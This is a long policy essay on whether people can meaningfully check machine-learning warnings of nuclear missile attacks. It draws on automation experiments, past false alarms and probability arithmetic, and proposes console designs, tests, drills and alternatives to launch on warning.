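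In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants used a fallible decision aid to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. They could check its advice with a calculator by giving up some of their payment. When more money was at stake, they checked more often and rejected more wrong advice, as the inequality predicts for a larger $L$.

In the same experiment, participants with a more transparent aid checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Apparently, seeing the aid's reasoning lowered their estimate of $w$ and took the place of an independent check. A similar substitution on the watch floor would be dangerous, because the raw images and the radar are the evidence that can contradict the model.

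This account may also help explain why explanations did not help people reject wrong advice. In the vehicle task, a student who wanted to find an error had to compare the program's graphs with the symbols on the map, condition by condition. That takes nearly as much effort as doing the calculation, while accepting advice that looks complete takes almost none. People in the 2025 experiments could choose for each mission whether to display the full reasoning. They displayed it on only 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in the other, and some never did. They asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when the penalty for mistakes was larger.

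An explanation can also make it easy to check the wrong thing. In the alien puzzles, the explanation let volunteers quickly confirm that an inferior medicine was valid. Swaroop and colleagues designed it that way because people could easily be satisfied with a valid medicine. Finding out whether a better one existed took more work.

The same problem arises when the model mistakes a sunlit cloud for a launch. An officer can confirm in five seconds that a heat map highlights the bright spot, but the chance $r$ that this check exposes the error is close to zero, because the heat map would also highlight the bright spot in a real launch. Looking up the sun's position might take 20 seconds and would be far more likely to expose the mistake. An explanation is useful to the officer if it points to a check of that kind, and few of the standard methods do.

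### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Miller thinks that once a machine recommends an answer, people tend to fixate on it, and any explanation of that answer keeps their attention there. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which software gives evidence for and against each possibility the person raises, without recommending one.

A console built this way would not display a launch score for the cloud. An officer who suspected a launch would see the evidence for it, that the source is bright, appeared suddenly and sits over a missile field, and the evidence against it, that the source hasn't moved. If the officer then asked about sunlight, the console would show the angle of the sun and the height of the clouds. Miller bases the proposal on research showing that experts usually form a few plausible ideas quickly, by intuition, and that good experts then look for evidence against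 an idea as well as evidence for it.

The proposal would avoid anchoring the officer to the machine's answer, and it would present evidence for the other side, which counterfactual explanations generally leave out. But it depends on the officer thinking of the right possibility. In 1983 nobody on Petrov's shift is known to have suggested reflected sunlight, and software that only answers questions would not have displayed that possibility. A fixed list of possibilities on the screen would help with known faults but might discourage people from thinking of others. The evidence may also come from the same learned model, so one error could distort the evidence on both sides.

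Miller limits the idea to medium- and high-stakes decisions that are infrequent and leave the decision maker time to explore options. Decisions about missile warnings are high-stakes and infrequent, but they don't leave that time.

In the experiments covered here, researchers tested parts of the idea but not the full version, with evidence for and against each hypothesis. In the closest test under time pressure, Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six health organisations 12 simulated cases each of badly injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked sometimes without AI support, sometimes with a display that organised the patient's information, and sometimes with the same display plus a recommendation that was occasionally wrong.

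Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the recommendation than with no support, but the organised information alone brought no reliable improvement. The difference between the two kinds of support was not statistically reliable, though with 35 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Neither kind made the clinicians slower. Some used the recommendation to check their own conclusion, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them. It appeared at the end of each case, when many had already made up their minds, so it worked as a second opinion.

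In a second test, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (*Deciphering Automation Transparency*) used the vehicle task and separated the recommendation from information about how the options compared. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. People did seem to study the information more closely when there was no recommendation, as Miller would predict. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate.

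The evidence therefore leans against removing the recommendation when people have seconds to decide. But both experiments measured how often people decided correctly across all cases, and a recommendation that is usually right will almost automatically raise that rate. The reason to consider Miller's proposal in missile warning is that people might catch a rare, confident error more often without a recommendation, and neither experiment settles whether they would.

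### From the laboratory to the watch floor

The most obvious difference is the participants. Students aged about 20 with an hour or less of training are poor stand-ins for officers who handle launches every shift. Swaroop and colleagues mention earlier work in which experts behaved much like online volunteers, but say that nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure. The 35 clinicians are the nearest comparison, since they make urgent decisions in their jobs.

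The stakes were also low. The vehicle experiments offered a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. Higher stakes might make an officer check more, as happened in the calculator experiment. They might also make the officer more reluctant to dismiss an alarm, because rejecting a real attack is a far worse mistake than a student picking the wrong drone.

The largest difference between these experiments and missile warning is how often the software is wrong. The illustrative sensor produces 1,000 false alarms and 5 real ones. At the students' rates, an officer would reject 72 percent of the false alarms and accept 85 percent of the real ones. The officer would then pass on about 284 alarms, of which 1.5 percent would be real. At the high-transparency rates, 1.7 percent would be real. When nearly every alarm is false, explanations that improve only the acceptance of real alarms barely raise the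 share of passed-on alarms that are real.

Real crews did much better than this, letting through only 6 of the 999 possible threats they evaluated from 1977 to 1983. They worked together, had separate sensors and expected most events to be harmless. An experiment in which a quarter of the advice is wrong can't reproduce that expectation.

The imbalance is reversed in routine work. A good learned model would label ordinary launches correctly nearly every time, so officers would learn that checking it is wasted effort. They could then trust its everyday labels too much and dismiss an attack alarm too readily, depending on which habit the alarm triggers. Participants in the vehicle task also learned after each mission whether they and the program had been right. Officers can get such feedback on test launches but have never received it on an attack. At the illustrative rate of 5 attacks in a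 million events, an experiment would need 200,000 events to include one attack on average.

People also differ in ways that averages hide. Swaroop and colleagues divided their volunteers into a half that often followed poor advice and a half that rarely did, and a volunteer's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. Under time pressure, the half that rarely followed poor advice did better than either the software alone or people alone, while the other half did no better than the software. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted the difference. To learn which officers would overrule a high-confidence machine warning, a warning centre would have to observe how they respond to such warnings, and the officer on duty during a false alarm could be of either type.

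## Whether the human can do more than accept or disregard the machine

Governments usually answer worries about AI in nuclear warning by promising that a person will decide. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview with two former US officials, quotes this promise and adds that Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year. A sceptic can reply that a government could keep the literal promise and gain nothing from it.

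In this argument, a person must respond within minutes to a machine-learning model's warning of an attack, but cannot find out why the model produced it and has no other evidence to examine. The person can accept or disregard the warning, but has no grounds for choosing either. Someone who always accepts the warnings adds only delay, and someone who occasionally rejects them without grounds rejects true and false warnings alike.

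Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. Write $A$ for an attack, $\bar A$ for no attack, $m$ for the model's output and $h$ for what the person reports after seeing it. The odds of an attack are then

$$\frac{P(A \mid m,h)}{P(\bar A \mid m,h)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\bar A)} \times \frac{P(m \mid A)}{P(m \mid \bar A)} \times \frac{P(h \mid m, A)}{P(h \mid m, \bar A)}$$

The last fraction measures what the person adds. If the person judges only from the model's output, $h$ is equally likely with or without an attack, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds of an attack don't change. An officer's confirmation could even do harm, because a president may mistake it for a second opinion.

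Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), he says he thinks there would probably be too little time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently, and that people would be unlikely to oppose a system that reported a launch. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) of Chatham House warns that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a wrong output from a neural network. She points to the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Those cases show that human oversight can fail, but not how often Patriot crews stopped a bad engagement.

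The argument assumes more than it needs to. Lack of time is enough by itself, since people can't use reasons or evidence they have no time to look at. Lack of both reasons and evidence is also enough, since extra hours don't help a person who has nothing to check. To do more than accept or disregard the warning, a person therefore needs some time and either a reason or some evidence. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that a warning leaves only two things to do.

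### Knowing when the model fails

The model gives the warning officer almost no useful reasons for its score. An explanation method might show that a bright, sudden source drove the score, but that would be true of both a rocket and a sunlit cloud.

An officer can make up for much of this by knowing when the model goes wrong. In a crisis, one alarm from the illustrative sensor means an 83 percent chance of attack. Suppose engineers have found that when the sun, a high cloud and the satellite line up, the model raises false alarms in 10 percent of harmless events, a hundred times the usual rate. An officer who looks up the sun's position and finds that alignment should put the chance of an attack at about 5 percent, even though the model's output hasn't changed and nobody has explained it.

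Petrov had this kind of knowledge in 1983. Chatham House notes that twelve Oko satellites had reportedly failed by then, and quotes Blair's view that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. With a learned model, engineers would have to look for the failures and teach them to the crews, and repeat this after every retraining. Officers would still know only about the failures someone had found.

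The commander who gives the attack assessment hears a confidence level over the phone and can't look at the frame. The commander can ask the officer whether this is one of the conditions in which the model fails. That question takes a few seconds and has a yes or no answer if someone has written the conditions down. Why the model raised an alarm would be a poor question, because the officer probably can't answer it.

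The leader may not know that there is a model to ask about. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, worries less about a machine that launches weapons than about "false confidence" in the information leaders receive. He writes that AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional command networks, may shape a leader's picture of events without the leader knowing. He wants leaders to know what role, if any, AI played in the recommendations they hear.

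Specialists disagree about how much AI is already in nuclear command and warning systems, so two advisers could give a president different answers. Shanahan found no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each counts as AI and whether each treats sensors as part of the command system.

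The way a warning is presented affects commanders and leaders more than officers, because commanders and leaders see less of the evidence behind it. Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of a green box reading "missile fueling identified" and a red flashing box reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could be based on the same satellite image. He thinks software can shape a nuclear decision through choices like this without making the decision itself.

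### Evidence the model has not used

In 1979 officers dismissed a missile warning without understanding why the computer had produced it, because they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Officers with independent evidence do not need an explanation of the model's warning. A warning officer still has such evidence if the radar and satellite reports arrive separately, but not if one fusion model processes both.

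In Blair's timeline, the radar evidence arrives at least six minutes after the confidence statement is due. Before that statement, the officer has the raw infrared images, the number and location of the launches, and whatever the crew knows about the day's politics. This evidence has some value, but the images come from the same satellite as the warning, so a false signal in the sensor will appear in them too.

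NORAD's commander is better placed to question a warning. According to Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, this commander "validates, characterizes, assesses, and warns" the American and Canadian governments of threats to North America. A team in the command centre correlates each event and sends its findings to the commander, Strategic Command, the Pentagon and Canada's command centre. The instruction lists early-warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, and another radar built for characterising attacks. The commander can have someone phone a radar crew and ask what is on their screen. The call provides an independent check only if the screen shows the radar's own data rather than output from the same fusion model that produced the warning.

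Only the leader, of everyone in the chain, can question the government suspected of attacking. A denial proves little, because an attacker would deny it too. An answer that the warning centre can check, such as the launch site and planned course of a research rocket, is much more useful. But a leader with seven minutes might not get through, and might not want to reveal that the warning system was in doubt.

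Evidence also has to reach someone who will use it. Chatham House describes how Soviet air defence shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, a few weeks before Petrov's alarm. Controllers had been tracking an American spy plane on radar, lost it, and picked up the airliner in its place. The fighter pilot following the airliner could see it and reported flashing lights. This independent evidence should have raised doubt, since a spy plane has little reason to show its lights, but the controllers did not change their identification. The pilot received the order to fire, and 269 people died.

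### Whether a model can count as one of the two confirmations

As software takes over more of the analysis, someone may propose counting a model's output as one of the two confirmations that dual phenomenology requires, especially when radars can't yet detect the missiles.

A model could draw on information the satellite doesn't have. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, suggests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could speed up assessment by combining sensor data with records of earlier launches. It could also bring in intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols. He treats this as an aid to the assessment and doesn't propose counting it as a confirmation.

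Counting a model's output as a second confirmation of an attack would be a mistake, for two reasons. First, evidence that an adversary has raised its readiness changes the probability of an attack, but it does not detect a missile. Such evidence would be present throughout a crisis, so if it counted, any false alarm from a single satellite would be confirmed immediately. Second, a model that reports a launch based on the satellite's data only restates the satellite's report. The warning network already guards against a simple version of this duplication. According to a passage quoted by Hayes, the network sends each sensor message over a fast line and a slower backup, then deletes the copy that arrives second so that nobody processes one event twice. That filter works on identical messages, so it would not recognise a model's verdict as a copy of the data the model was fed.

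The people who have taken public positions leave this question largely open. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's interview that it is "profoundly wrong" to demand no AI in nuclear command systems. He expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning, but says the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. His position would therefore permit a confirmation, which informs that decision without making it. Wolfsthal is warier, and lists software that infers an adversary's intent among the small and subtle applications that could affect human control of nuclear decisions.

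A workable rule for confirming a warning would count only the separate sensors that detected the attack, however many analyses were run on their data. A radar report processed by one learned filter could still confirm a satellite report processed by another, because the radar has measured an echo from a real object. Engineers would then have to check that the two filters don't fail together, for example because the same contractor trained both on the same simulated attack.

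### Where the minutes go

The sceptic's strongest argument is the lack of time. Shanahan warns that in an actual emergency nobody might be free to ask what part AI played in the intelligence behind a recommendation. He is right about the leader, who can't audit a model in seven minutes, but less clearly right about an officer with a short list of known failures, who might need only 20 of their 180 seconds to look up the sun's position. In a submarine attack, the procedure leaves the president between 90 seconds and no time at all, and nobody has time to question the warning.

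Supporters of AI in missile warning say it would give leaders more time. Messmer thinks faster pattern recognition could leave them longer to decide and de-escalate. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that a president with a few more minutes and better information could make a more prudent choice, which might include riding out the attack.

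On Blair's timeline, the step that a faster model could shorten is the three minutes in which warning officers check the data. The satellite registers a launch within about a minute, which software can do little to reduce, and staff then need five minutes for phone calls. Eliminating the officers' check would raise the president's time from seven minutes to ten, but it would remove the people best able to notice an error. A model that estimates intent could give notice hours earlier, but no sensor can confirm intent.

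Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop also warned that AI analysis might encourage quicker decisions and so shorten the time it was meant to extend. They added that governments can create decision time in other ways that may carry less risk. At a later roundtable held by the federation, one panellist argued that delay is useful in itself, because slow human channels between governments give a crisis a chance to cool. The Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in July 2025 asked nuclear states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

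The deadline comes from a policy of launching on warning, and a state that intends to ride out an attack does not face it. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute on digital change, states that plan to launch on warning hand more of the work to AI because their warning times are shrinking.

### Acting without deciding whether the warning is true

Even a person with no reasons, no evidence and almost no time can take steps between launching and dismissing the warning. The table lists these steps. The times come from Blair's timeline and the June 1980 alarm, and the drawbacks are inferences.

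| Step | Who can take it | How long it takes | Cost if the warning is false | Cost if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a radar crew for its own reading | Officer or commander | Seconds to call, but the radar may see nothing before minute 10 | Almost none | Almost none |
| State lower confidence | Officer or commander | None | None | The leader may hesitate |
| Start or launch aircraft and airborne command posts | Commander | Under two minutes to order crews to their engines | The adversary may see preparations for war | Small |
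| Wait for a detonation | Leader | Until minute 27 to 30 | None | Silos, and perhaps the leader |

An officer who lowers the confidence level from high to medium because the model's output looks odd does not slow the process, since both levels lead to a call to the president. The lower level helps only if the president treats it differently. A statement of system confidence, like those NORAD gave in 1980, would convey more, because an officer could use it to warn that the model may be operating outside the conditions it was tested in.

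Moving aircraft protects forces without committing anyone to an attack, which is why SAC sent its crews to their bombers in 1980 while it still doubted its own screens. But it also makes American intent harder for the other side to judge. Aguirre writes that it will get harder to tell an adversary's real intent from the noise of AI exercises, tests and updates. An adversary that uses a model to infer intent would enter the fact that American bombers had started their engines, and its warning officers would then read their own screens with a higher estimate of danger in mind. The 1980 alert lasted about half an hour, long enough for that to happen.

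Waiting for a detonation settles whether the attack is real without relying on a model that classifies plumes. According to Hayes, the United States has a separate network of satellite-borne sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, and its reports go to all users of strategic missile warning. A sunlit cloud that fools an infrared filter can't produce a nuclear flash. The leader would have to insist on a report from those sensors, though, because a warning display can also show impacts that nobody has detected. In June 1980 the Pentagon's screen showed 220 warheads as already landed. A first detonation also doesn't show how many more are coming. The warning network would be damaged by then, and according to the instruction, its surviving parts are expected to deliver information more slowly.

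How good the evidence must be before a leader launches early depends on how these costs compare. Let $F$ be the harm of launching on a false alarm, and $W$ the extra harm of waiting if the attack is real. Launching before impact makes sense only if

$$\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})} > \frac{F}{W}$$

If a leader thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the silos, the odds of an attack must be better than 100 to 1 to justify launching. In the illustrative crisis, a single alarm gives odds of 5 to 1. Two sensors that share one in ten false alarms give 49 to 1, which a commander might well report as high confidence, but the leader should still wait. Two independent sensors give about 4,900 to 1, which makes launching defensible by that standard. A leader who thinks the mistake would be 10,000 times as bad should wait even with two independent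 sensors.

A model that reads sensor data cannot supply $F$ or $W$, which are judgements about what a country stands to lose and what it is willing to do to others. A leader can form these judgements in peacetime, with as much time and advice as they need. They are the clearest case of a person adding something that the machine's output does not contain.

### Relying on a machine that nobody can explain

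Long answers the worry about opacity by noting that computers already process the infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation. He judges the added risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the existing system's, but he offers no figures, and outsiders have none either. Still, no president could explain how a phased-array radar separates a warhead from a satellite, and presidents rely on radars because they have worked.

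Philosophers of medicine have defended this attitude toward learned models. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments before anyone understood them. They prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing its mechanism, and plausible theories about how the body works have led them to harmful treatments. London concluded that a decision aid should have to be shown to be accurate in its intended use, and that insisting on an explanation could deny patients a better tool.

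Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related case in 2021 under the name of computational reliabilism. On this view a person may justifiably believe a program's result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the steps. They look for reliability in four places, and missile warning does unevenly on them:

- **Verification and validation**, meaning tests that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match the world. Engineers can do this for rocket launches. For an attack they can compare the program only with a simulation.
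- **Robustness**, meaning that small changes in the input or the settings don't overturn the result. Engineers can test this too, within the range of inputs they think of.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The record covers thousands of launches a year and no nuclear attack.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts know a great deal about rockets and sensors, but none has seen a nuclear missile attack.

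The reliabilist argument supports relying on a learned model for a narrow claim, such as that a hot, rising object left a certain place at a certain time. If the model has been right about thousands of launches, an officer can rely on it without knowing why it is right this time, much as a doctor can prescribe aspirin without knowing how it works. No such record exists for the broader claim that a nuclear attack is under way. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a doctor needs more than reliability in order to act, and that somebody still has to deliberate about what to do with a trustworthy result.

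The radars and satellites have no record in a nuclear attack either, which greatly narrows the difference between them and learned models. But engineers understand the sensors well enough to calculate how they would behave in conditions nobody has tested. They can work out from the optics and electronics how an infrared detector would respond to 500 plumes at once. With a large learned model, they can only run it on 500 simulated plumes, and the result depends on how good the simulation is. Messmer similarly argues that a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one.

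Crews must also remain able to judge how reliable the system is. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that crews who rely on automation would lose their skills and panic if the system failed. Such a crew would also have stopped learning how the system fails, which is the knowledge that lets an officer discount an alarm.

### A true warning that nobody believes

The danger discussed so far is a false alarm, but people could also ignore a true warning because they distrust a model they can't question. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that scepticism towards AI can lead people to disregard valuable analysis.

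The risk of rejecting a real warning is highest where the model is most useful. Suppose a model detects a dim hypersonic weapon from a pattern too faint for a person to see. The officer finds nothing in the raw image, and no radar covers the area yet. By the reasoning that worked in 1979, an empty image and no radar detection are grounds for rejecting the alarm, but an officer should expect both during a real attack by this kind of weapon. A rule that crews must reject any alarm they can't confirm by eye would discard all the warnings that only the model can give.

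The harm from wrongly disregarding a warning depends on who receives it. In theatre warning a false alarm does little harm, so crews there should act on an unexplained output. A US president faces a different tradeoff because American submarines on patrol would survive an attack. A president who wrongly waits would lose silos and possibly his or her life, but the country would still be able to retaliate.

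States with less secure forces have more to lose by waiting. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop described China's missile submarines as noisy and easier to find, and some thought China was enlarging its arsenal because it worried its forces might not survive. In the inequality above, such a government has a larger $W$, so weaker evidence would be enough for it to launch early. It might also be the most tempted to trust a machine it can't question. American tracking technology could add to the pressure to launch early, since Shanahan thinks AI that can locate mobile launchers and submarines would increase the incentive to strike first.

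For an unexplained alarm, steps short of launch are better than either accepting or disregarding it. The officer passes the alarm up with the reason for doubt, the commander gets the aircraft moving if the political situation allows it, and the president waits. This makes some use of a true warning without requiring anyone to treat the model as right, but it works only for a country that can safely wait.

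### What a leader can answer for

Strategic Command holds that people remain responsible. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025, in testimony quoted by Shanahan, that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Wolfsthal and his colleague Oliver Stephenson write that nuclear operations have always allowed investigators to trace a decision to a responsible official, and they advise great caution about anything that weakens this accountability.

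Holding someone answerable normally requires that the person could have known better and acted differently. A president who launched because a model mistook sunlight for missiles did not cause that error and couldn't have found it in seven minutes, so blaming him or her for the misreading would be unfair. But the president could have waited, and can fairly be asked why he or she did not. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses. If the menu leaves out waiting, the person who approved its design shares responsibility for the decision.

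Others in the chain can answer for narrower decisions. A warning officer can answer for not checking a known fault when there was time. A commander can answer for reporting high confidence based on one sensor and a model that used data from the same sensor. Those who bought the model can answer for whether anyone looked for its failures and whether they told the crews. The leader answers for the largest decision, keeping launch on warning available, which means accepting that a few people will have to judge the machine's output in minutes. Leaders make that decision in peacetime, and the model's opacity doesn't prevent anyone from questioning them about it.

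## Designs and rules that would keep a warning open to question

When an alarm sounds, the officer on duty has only the checks already built into the system. Engineers and commanders can preserve some of these checks when they adopt a learned model, and a government can change how long people have to use them. The evidence for each remedy is mostly indirect and comes from past false alarms, arithmetic, and experiments with volunteers.

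### One sensor channel without a learned model

Engineers could use machine learning on satellite data but not on radar data. Learned models are more useful for satellites, which have more clutter to sort, while ordinary physics is enough to calculate a ballistic warhead's landing point from a radar track. Commanders would then have one report that didn't depend on training data, so a mistake learned in training could not produce both the satellite and radar reports of an attack.

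The rule doesn't lengthen the procedure, but it could leave more attacks unconfirmed. The table below uses invented figures for dim missiles. The satellite raises an alarm in 99 percent of attacks, ordinary radar software in 50 percent, and a learned radar model in 80 percent. The radar model also repeats one in ten of the satellite's false alarms, because one contractor trained both the satellite and radar models on the same simulations. The ordinary software repeats one in a thousand. The chances of attack before any alarm, on a quiet day and in a crisis, are the same as in the earlier examples.

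| | Learned models on both sensors | Ordinary software on the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that both sensors report | About 79 in 100 | About 50 in 100 |
| Chance of attack when both report one, quiet day | 3.8% | 71% |
| Chance of attack when both report one, crisis | 97.5% | 99.96% |

With ordinary radar software, about 30 more attacks in every 100 go unconfirmed, which is a serious drawback and the main objection to the rule. But a double alarm is then much stronger evidence of a real attack. Even in a crisis, the odds that the attack is real are about 2,500 to 1 with the protected radar and 40 to 1 without it. A leader who wants odds of at least 100 to 1 before launching would have to wait if the radar were not protected.

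Engineers could recover some of the loss by showing a learned radar model's output on a separate display and not counting it as a confirmation. An officer who noticed a faint track on that display could phone the radar crew about that patch of sky.

The protection is also easy to lose without anyone noticing. A satellite alarm can be used to point a radar at a particular area. If engineers also let the alarm lower the radar's detection threshold there, the radar becomes more likely to confirm a false alarm. People also tend to give tools new uses. After a roundtable in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed "firebreaks", under which a tool introduced for a support task could not move to a more sensitive one without new tests and fresh authorisation. That rule would suit a ground system that the Space Force plans to upgrade every year.

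### Raw data beside the score

A console could show the infrared frames and each sensor's own report next to the model's score. Falcone and colleagues explain that crews need them because an operator reading a radar display decides whether a missile is there, while one reading a model's output may learn only whether an attack is in progress. They add that because attacks are so rare, the model will correctly report "no attack" day after day, and its users may come to think it more accurate than it is.

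A console could hide the model's score until the officer has recorded a first impression. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, volunteers who had to answer before seeing the software's advice took about 14 seconds longer but followed poor advice less often. An officer would have time for a similar delay on one alert, but not on each of 2,020 missiles.

The main objection to having officers record their own judgment first is that some missiles are too faint for a person to see. An officer who has already recorded "nothing there" may find it harder to accept a correct alarm from the model. A console could reduce this risk by marking alarms that rest on signals too faint to see, so that the officer doesn't treat an empty image as evidence against them.

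Raw data also give little protection if an attacker has altered them. Falcone and colleagues describe two forms of spoofing, one that hides real missiles and one that creates imaginary ones. If the false data enter before the stream splits between the model and the console, both will receive them. A separate line from the sensor, like the direct feeds that exposed the faulty machine in June 1980, is safer than a second window on the same screen. It also costs more, because somebody has to maintain the line and train crews to read it.

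### What the crew does when the model abstains

A model that displays "cannot judge" helps only if the crew has a rule for what to do next. If officers reported each abstention up the chain as medium confidence, a model that abstained on only 1 percent of events would trigger a call to the president about every ten days.

If officers treated an abstention as no warning, they would get no alarm for any attack the model was too uncertain to classify. A model that abstained in half of all attacks would then miss at least half of them.

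It would be better to treat an abstention by the model as an instrument failure. The officer would then set the model aside and report separately on the equipment and on the possible attack, somewhat as NORAD did in its 1980 statements of system confidence. The three levels of attack confidence in Blair's account (none, medium and high) give an officer no obvious way to report that the evidence is too poor to judge. The model would also have to abstain early. If the console treated any answer later than 20 seconds as an abstention, the officer would still have 160 seconds.

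An attacker could, however, deliberately make the model abstain by jamming or by using decoys that look unlike anything in the archive. Falcone and colleagues worry that an adversary could launch a real strike and add cyberattacks to make the president more uncertain and so prevent retaliation. Crews would therefore have to practise working without the model, perhaps for whole shifts, and a centre that did this would need more officers or have to accept slower sorting.

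### A reason card written in peacetime

Explanation methods produce a new reason for every alert, which the officer has to interpret on the spot. Engineers and physicists could instead write a short card in advance, with fixed questions about the situation, and let ordinary software fill in the answers. For a cloud that reflects sunlight, it might look like this:

| Line on the card | Answer |
|---|---|
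| Sensors that have reported | Satellite only |
| Sensors that cannot have seen it yet | Radars, until about minute 10 |
| Known causes of false alarms present now | Sun, high cloud and satellite in line |
| Learned models involved | Infrared filter; none on the radar |

An officer could read the card in about ten seconds. The third line is the most useful, because in the earlier crisis example it would change the estimate of an attack from probable to unlikely. The second line would stop an officer from treating the lack of a radar detection as evidence against an attack when no radar could have seen the missile.

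The last line would be useful to a commander or a president. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. A card sent with the warning could include that disclosure when nobody has time to ask for it.

The president already has a binder of reference material for urgent nuclear decisions, the Nuclear Decision Handbook or Black Book, which Austin Long describes in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists. Long asks whether putting the same material on a tablet would change the decision, and he advises considerable caution about each step from paper towards an interactive adviser. The same caution supports keeping the card fixed and not letting a language model rewrite it during an alert.

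There is little direct evidence that a card would improve decisions. Mastrianni and colleagues found that clinicians gained no reliable benefit from an organised display alone. But that display arranged facts the clinicians already had, whereas the card would add a known failure condition that an officer might not think of.

An attacker could also exploit the card. If the alignment lasts ten minutes a day, an attack at a random time has a 1 in 144 chance of falling within it, but an attacker could choose those ten minutes without stealing the card, since anyone who knows the satellite's orbit can calculate the sun's angle. The card should therefore tell the officer to check a satellite with a different view, and should never by itself be a reason to dismiss an alarm.

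### Tests against rare natural events

Testers have to find the conditions in which the model fails before anyone can print them on a card. Past false alarms supply a first set of tests, including reflected sunlight, an echo from the Moon, a falling rocket body and a research rocket. Testers could replay recordings of such events through the model, change the position, brightness and weather, and write down when it fails. The results would improve the card without changing anything else on the officer's console.

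Testing the model in advance takes no time from a real warning, but it needs a lot of data. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 independent sunlit clouds without a single false alarm before they could claim that the model fails on fewer than 1 percent of such clouds. Simulated copies of the same cloud would not count as independent. If engineers retrain the model every year, the testers have to start again each time.

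Tests must also measure missed attacks. A contractor can pass a false-alarm test by raising the alarm threshold, which makes the model miss more faint missiles. Falcone and colleagues add that a model trained too heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles may misclassify a new North Korean one. Each certificate should therefore state both error rates and the kinds of missile used to measure them.

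Specialists at the February 2026 roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes a general certificate hard to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing each use separately for false alarms, adversarial manipulation, and drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. It also recommends testing the people and the model together, and its policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes testing operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

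Under the memo, the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would carry out the assessments, with advice from the agency that maintains nuclear warheads and from the Pentagon's research agency. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it also wants the tools, so the testers would not be fully independent unless someone else could refuse approval. Even independent testers would face the hardest problem, which is that they can test the tools only on rare events that they think of or have recorded.

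### Drills in which the model is wrong

Commanders could run drills in which the model raises a false alarm with high confidence, and others in which it misses a real attack. Officers would practise rejecting the output and see what each failure looks like on the console. In the vehicle experiments, a fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the program was unreliable, and drills could teach officers the particular conditions in which the model is unreliable.

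Drills could also show who trusts the machine too much. If passing meant catching the model's error in at least nine of ten drills, an officer who catches half of such errors would pass about 1 percent of the time, and one who catches 90 percent would pass about 74 percent of the time. One set of ten drills would therefore wrongly fail some good officers. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in another essay for the Federation of American Scientists that the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people in nuclear jobs, should expand to deal with the spread of AI. Drill results would be more useful for this vetting than questionnaires, which only weakly predicted who would follow poor advice.

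If the model is wrong in most drills, officers may learn to dismiss its alarms and so miss a real attack. Some drills should therefore simulate an attack that only the model can detect. The drills also need equipment with no connection to the warning network, to avoid a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm.

### Ending reliance on launch on warning

The designs above all take time from the same few minutes. A government could instead remove the deadline by planning never to depend on launching before impact.

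Falcone and colleagues propose "decide under attack", an idea they take from Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. After a warning, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to attack after a delay, and could cancel the order if the warning proved false. The order would stand if the president died or lost contact. In their fictional scenario, the sergeant at Buckley reports the alert and then keeps checking it, without fearing that a correction would come too late.

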